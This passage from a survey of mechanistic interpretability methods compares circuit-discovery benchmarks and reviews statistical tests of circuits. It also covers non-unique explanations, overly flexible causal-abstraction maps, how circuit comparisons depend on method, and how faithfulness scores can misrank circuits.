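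Results from 2026 show the same split. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6. If that score is CPR, the measure the paper uses for its own comparisons, its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full models do. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares Matryoshka attribution with its own method, JuntaLearner, on circuits made of whole components. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner's developers ran this comparison, but the overshoot is still a problem for anyone who wants to explain the model as it is.

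### No entry from singular-value decomposition

None of the methods tested in *InterpBench*, *MIB* or the 2025 competition decomposes a weight matrix or a matrix of gradients by SVD, so there is no direct comparison between SVD and causal interventions on these shared tasks. The studies that tested singular directions by intervention used their own tasks and measures, so their results can't replace that comparison.

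The method in the benchmark most similar to SVD is principal component analysis, which Mueller and colleagues applied to activations. They included it in a second part of the benchmark, which tests how well a method finds directions that represent a given variable, such as the country a city is in. The score is the share of interchange interventions that change the output as expected. On the country variable in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, the principal components scored 48 per cent and the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector scored 53. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the same interventions that the score measures, scored 58.

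This result provides little evidence about SVD of the weights, because the directions in which activations vary most need not be those that a weight matrix reads or writes most strongly. But the same part of the benchmark would accept an entry based on singular directions, because it allows any reversible change of coordinates, such as the rotation given by a full set of singular directions.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

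A benchmark score ranks methods against each other. It doesn't say whether any of their circuits is good enough to support the claims people make for it. Shi and colleagues (2024) turned those claims into statistical tests. As Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the tests cover three properties:

- **Preservation:** the circuit alone keeps the model's behaviour.
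- **Localisation:** the behaviour depends on the circuit and not on the rest of the network.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary parts.

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into networks came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

A check by Gupta and colleagues shows why localisation is hard to satisfy. They resampled one component of GPT-2 small at a time on 10,000 indirect-object prompts and counted how often the answer changed. The median was 1.4 per cent for heads in the published circuit and 0.8 per cent for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Resampling the first MLP layer, which the circuit leaves out, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

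In the network that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a simplified version of the same circuit, the corresponding medians were 99 per cent and zero. Backup heads may account for some of the small effects in GPT-2. Even so, a trained model doesn't divide neatly into parts that matter and parts that don't, and a method's success on built-in circuits doesn't show that it can separate the two in a model like GPT-2.

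### Several explanations for one network

An explanation that passes the tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in small trained MLPs in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. The explanations may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

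The researchers found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, they found several places in the network where it fitted. Neither the location nor the algorithm was unique, even under strict causal criteria.

Suppose a network decides whether exactly one of two switches is on. One group of units checks that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Another group checks whether only the first switch is on or only the second is. Each group produces 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the network outputs the larger number.

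If an experimenter disables either group by setting its result to 0, the other still gives the right answer every time. Each group therefore looks like a complete explanation, although the two use different algorithms in different places. Resampling would reveal the mistake in this network, since a misleading 1 from the group left out of the explanation would change some answers. In a larger network, an experimenter can't rely on any one ablation to reveal it.

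*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination: several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. It warns that explanations that fit the tested inputs equally well can make different predictions for new ones, and that the risk of finding a false explanation grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. The problem also occurs beyond toy networks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2026) found structurally distinct circuits for the same task in a large language model by penalising overlap between them.

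### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction maps a network's activations to the variables in an explanation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a flexible enough map can fit almost any explanation. Arad and colleagues write that such a map can locate features that are not in the model.

Suppose a network receives two bits, copies them both into its hidden layer, and compares them only in its last layer. Someone claims that the hidden layer already contains the verdict "same" or "different". A flexible map can translate the hidden layer to fit this claim:

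| Hidden layer | Verdict, according to the map | First bit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Same | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Different | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Different | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Same | 1 |

To test the claim, an experimenter starts with the hidden layer at (0, 0), changes its verdict to "different" and keeps the first bit. The map translates this back into (0, 1), and the network outputs "different", as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the claim gets a perfect score. But the map makes the comparison that the claim attributes to the hidden layer.

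The 2025 competition included two methods that add nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search during training. Both raised the average score on the country variable in Llama-3.1 8B from 58 to 70 per cent. The more flexible method did no better than the simpler one, which suggests that extra flexibility wasn't the main source of the gain. Arad and colleagues still want further controls before accepting that the learned features belong to the model.

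Singular directions are less open to this objection because the weight matrix determines them, so a researcher can't adjust them to fit an explanation. The researcher still chooses which directions to discuss and how to label them, which leaves some room for a false match.

### Comparing two circuits

Whether two circuits count as the same depends on the method of comparison. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They then extracted circuits from an ordinary version and from one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero.

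When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, the circuits overlapped little, and sometimes hardly more than random ones would. The overlap was high among the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule had decided which to include. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. If hundreds of heads tie and the rule always takes the lowest-numbered ones, it will select the same heads in both models whatever the heads do.

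This comparison involves two separately trained models, which may use different mechanisms. Depending on the measure of overlap, a researcher could use the same extracted circuits to report either a shared mechanism or almost no common structure. The comparison doesn't show which measure is right. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies state which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

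### When the better circuit gets the worse score

Most methods search for the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues asked whether a more correct circuit scores higher when one is already available. If it doesn't, they call this an objective-level recovery gap, because a stronger search can't fix it.

Their test compares two circuits of the same size on two measures. The first is the faithfulness score, computed on one set of prompts. The second is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. In the task of completing a year with a later one, any later year counts as correct. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

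Geng and colleagues tested KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference as scores. They calculated each one after replacing the signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. For the measure on new prompts, they always used values from other prompts.

The table covers circuits that four automated methods found for four tasks in trained language models, with KL divergence as the score. Each entry gives the share of pairs misranked, followed by the average loss on new prompts, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

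| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the score made little difference. With resampling and all four methods combined, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs, logit difference 16.4 per cent and probability difference 17.6 per cent.

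Misranking is therefore common, but with resampling the average loss is two points or less. The largest losses came from circuits that the researchers had deliberately altered and then scored with zero ablation. For these circuits, zero ablation misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs on the later-year task, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Misranking rates are higher for mean and zero ablation partly because the second measure uses resampling, so the two measures also differ in how they disable the rest of the network.

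Some of the misranking arises because KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but it chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 chooses the model's answer, but its divergence is about 1.57. The first circuit ranks higher on KL divergence and the second on answer agreement. The first is arguably the better account of the model, so the score isn't always wrong when the two measures disagree. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings need not match.

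They think the main cause is that replacing signals outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of those signals to their normal values, without changing either circuit. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that made KL divergence rank the better circuit higher, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of incoming signals was enough.

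This is good evidence that a few outside signals can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful. It is weaker evidence that such signals explain misranking in general, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that the score ranks correctly, to see how often the ranking reverses.

Testing whether a circuit gives the model's answers on new prompts also has limits. The published indirect-object circuit did so 99 per cent of the time, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34 per cent of the time, and several automated methods found slightly better circuits of the same size. Low agreement can show that a circuit has failed to recover the mechanism. However, two circuits can give identical answers by different routes, so agreement alone can't confirm that a circuit has recovered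 it.

### Useful without being unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If several explanations let someone correctly predict when a model will fail, or change one behaviour without disturbing others, it may not matter which one they use.

Sheng and Fu's experiments offer some support. They identified components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules, but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs and left accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact. The extracted circuits therefore contained components with a selective effect, even though another extraction method might have produced a different list.

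Different explanations may also agree at a coarser level. Sheng and Fu cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithms and component types can persist across training and model sizes while the individual attention heads change. A claim that a model detects a repeated name and then suppresses it could still be true even if explanations disagree about which heads do the suppressing.

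The reply would be much stronger if researchers tested it directly. They could collect several incompatible explanations that pass the same causal tests, then use each to predict the effect of an intervention not used to find them, on new kinds of input. If the predictions agreed and were right, the choice of explanation would not matter for that purpose. If they disagreed, the experiment would help eliminate some of the explanations.

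*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that current benchmarks test where a circuit is but rarely test explanations of what its parts do. It proposes a benchmark for such explanations, based on the *InterpBench* networks.

Usefulness is a weaker defence of an explanation when the claim is about parameters. Two explanations based on different weights may both lead to successful edits, as happened with the randomly chosen attention heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment. But if each is meant to identify the weights that produce the behaviour, at least one is wrong or incomplete.
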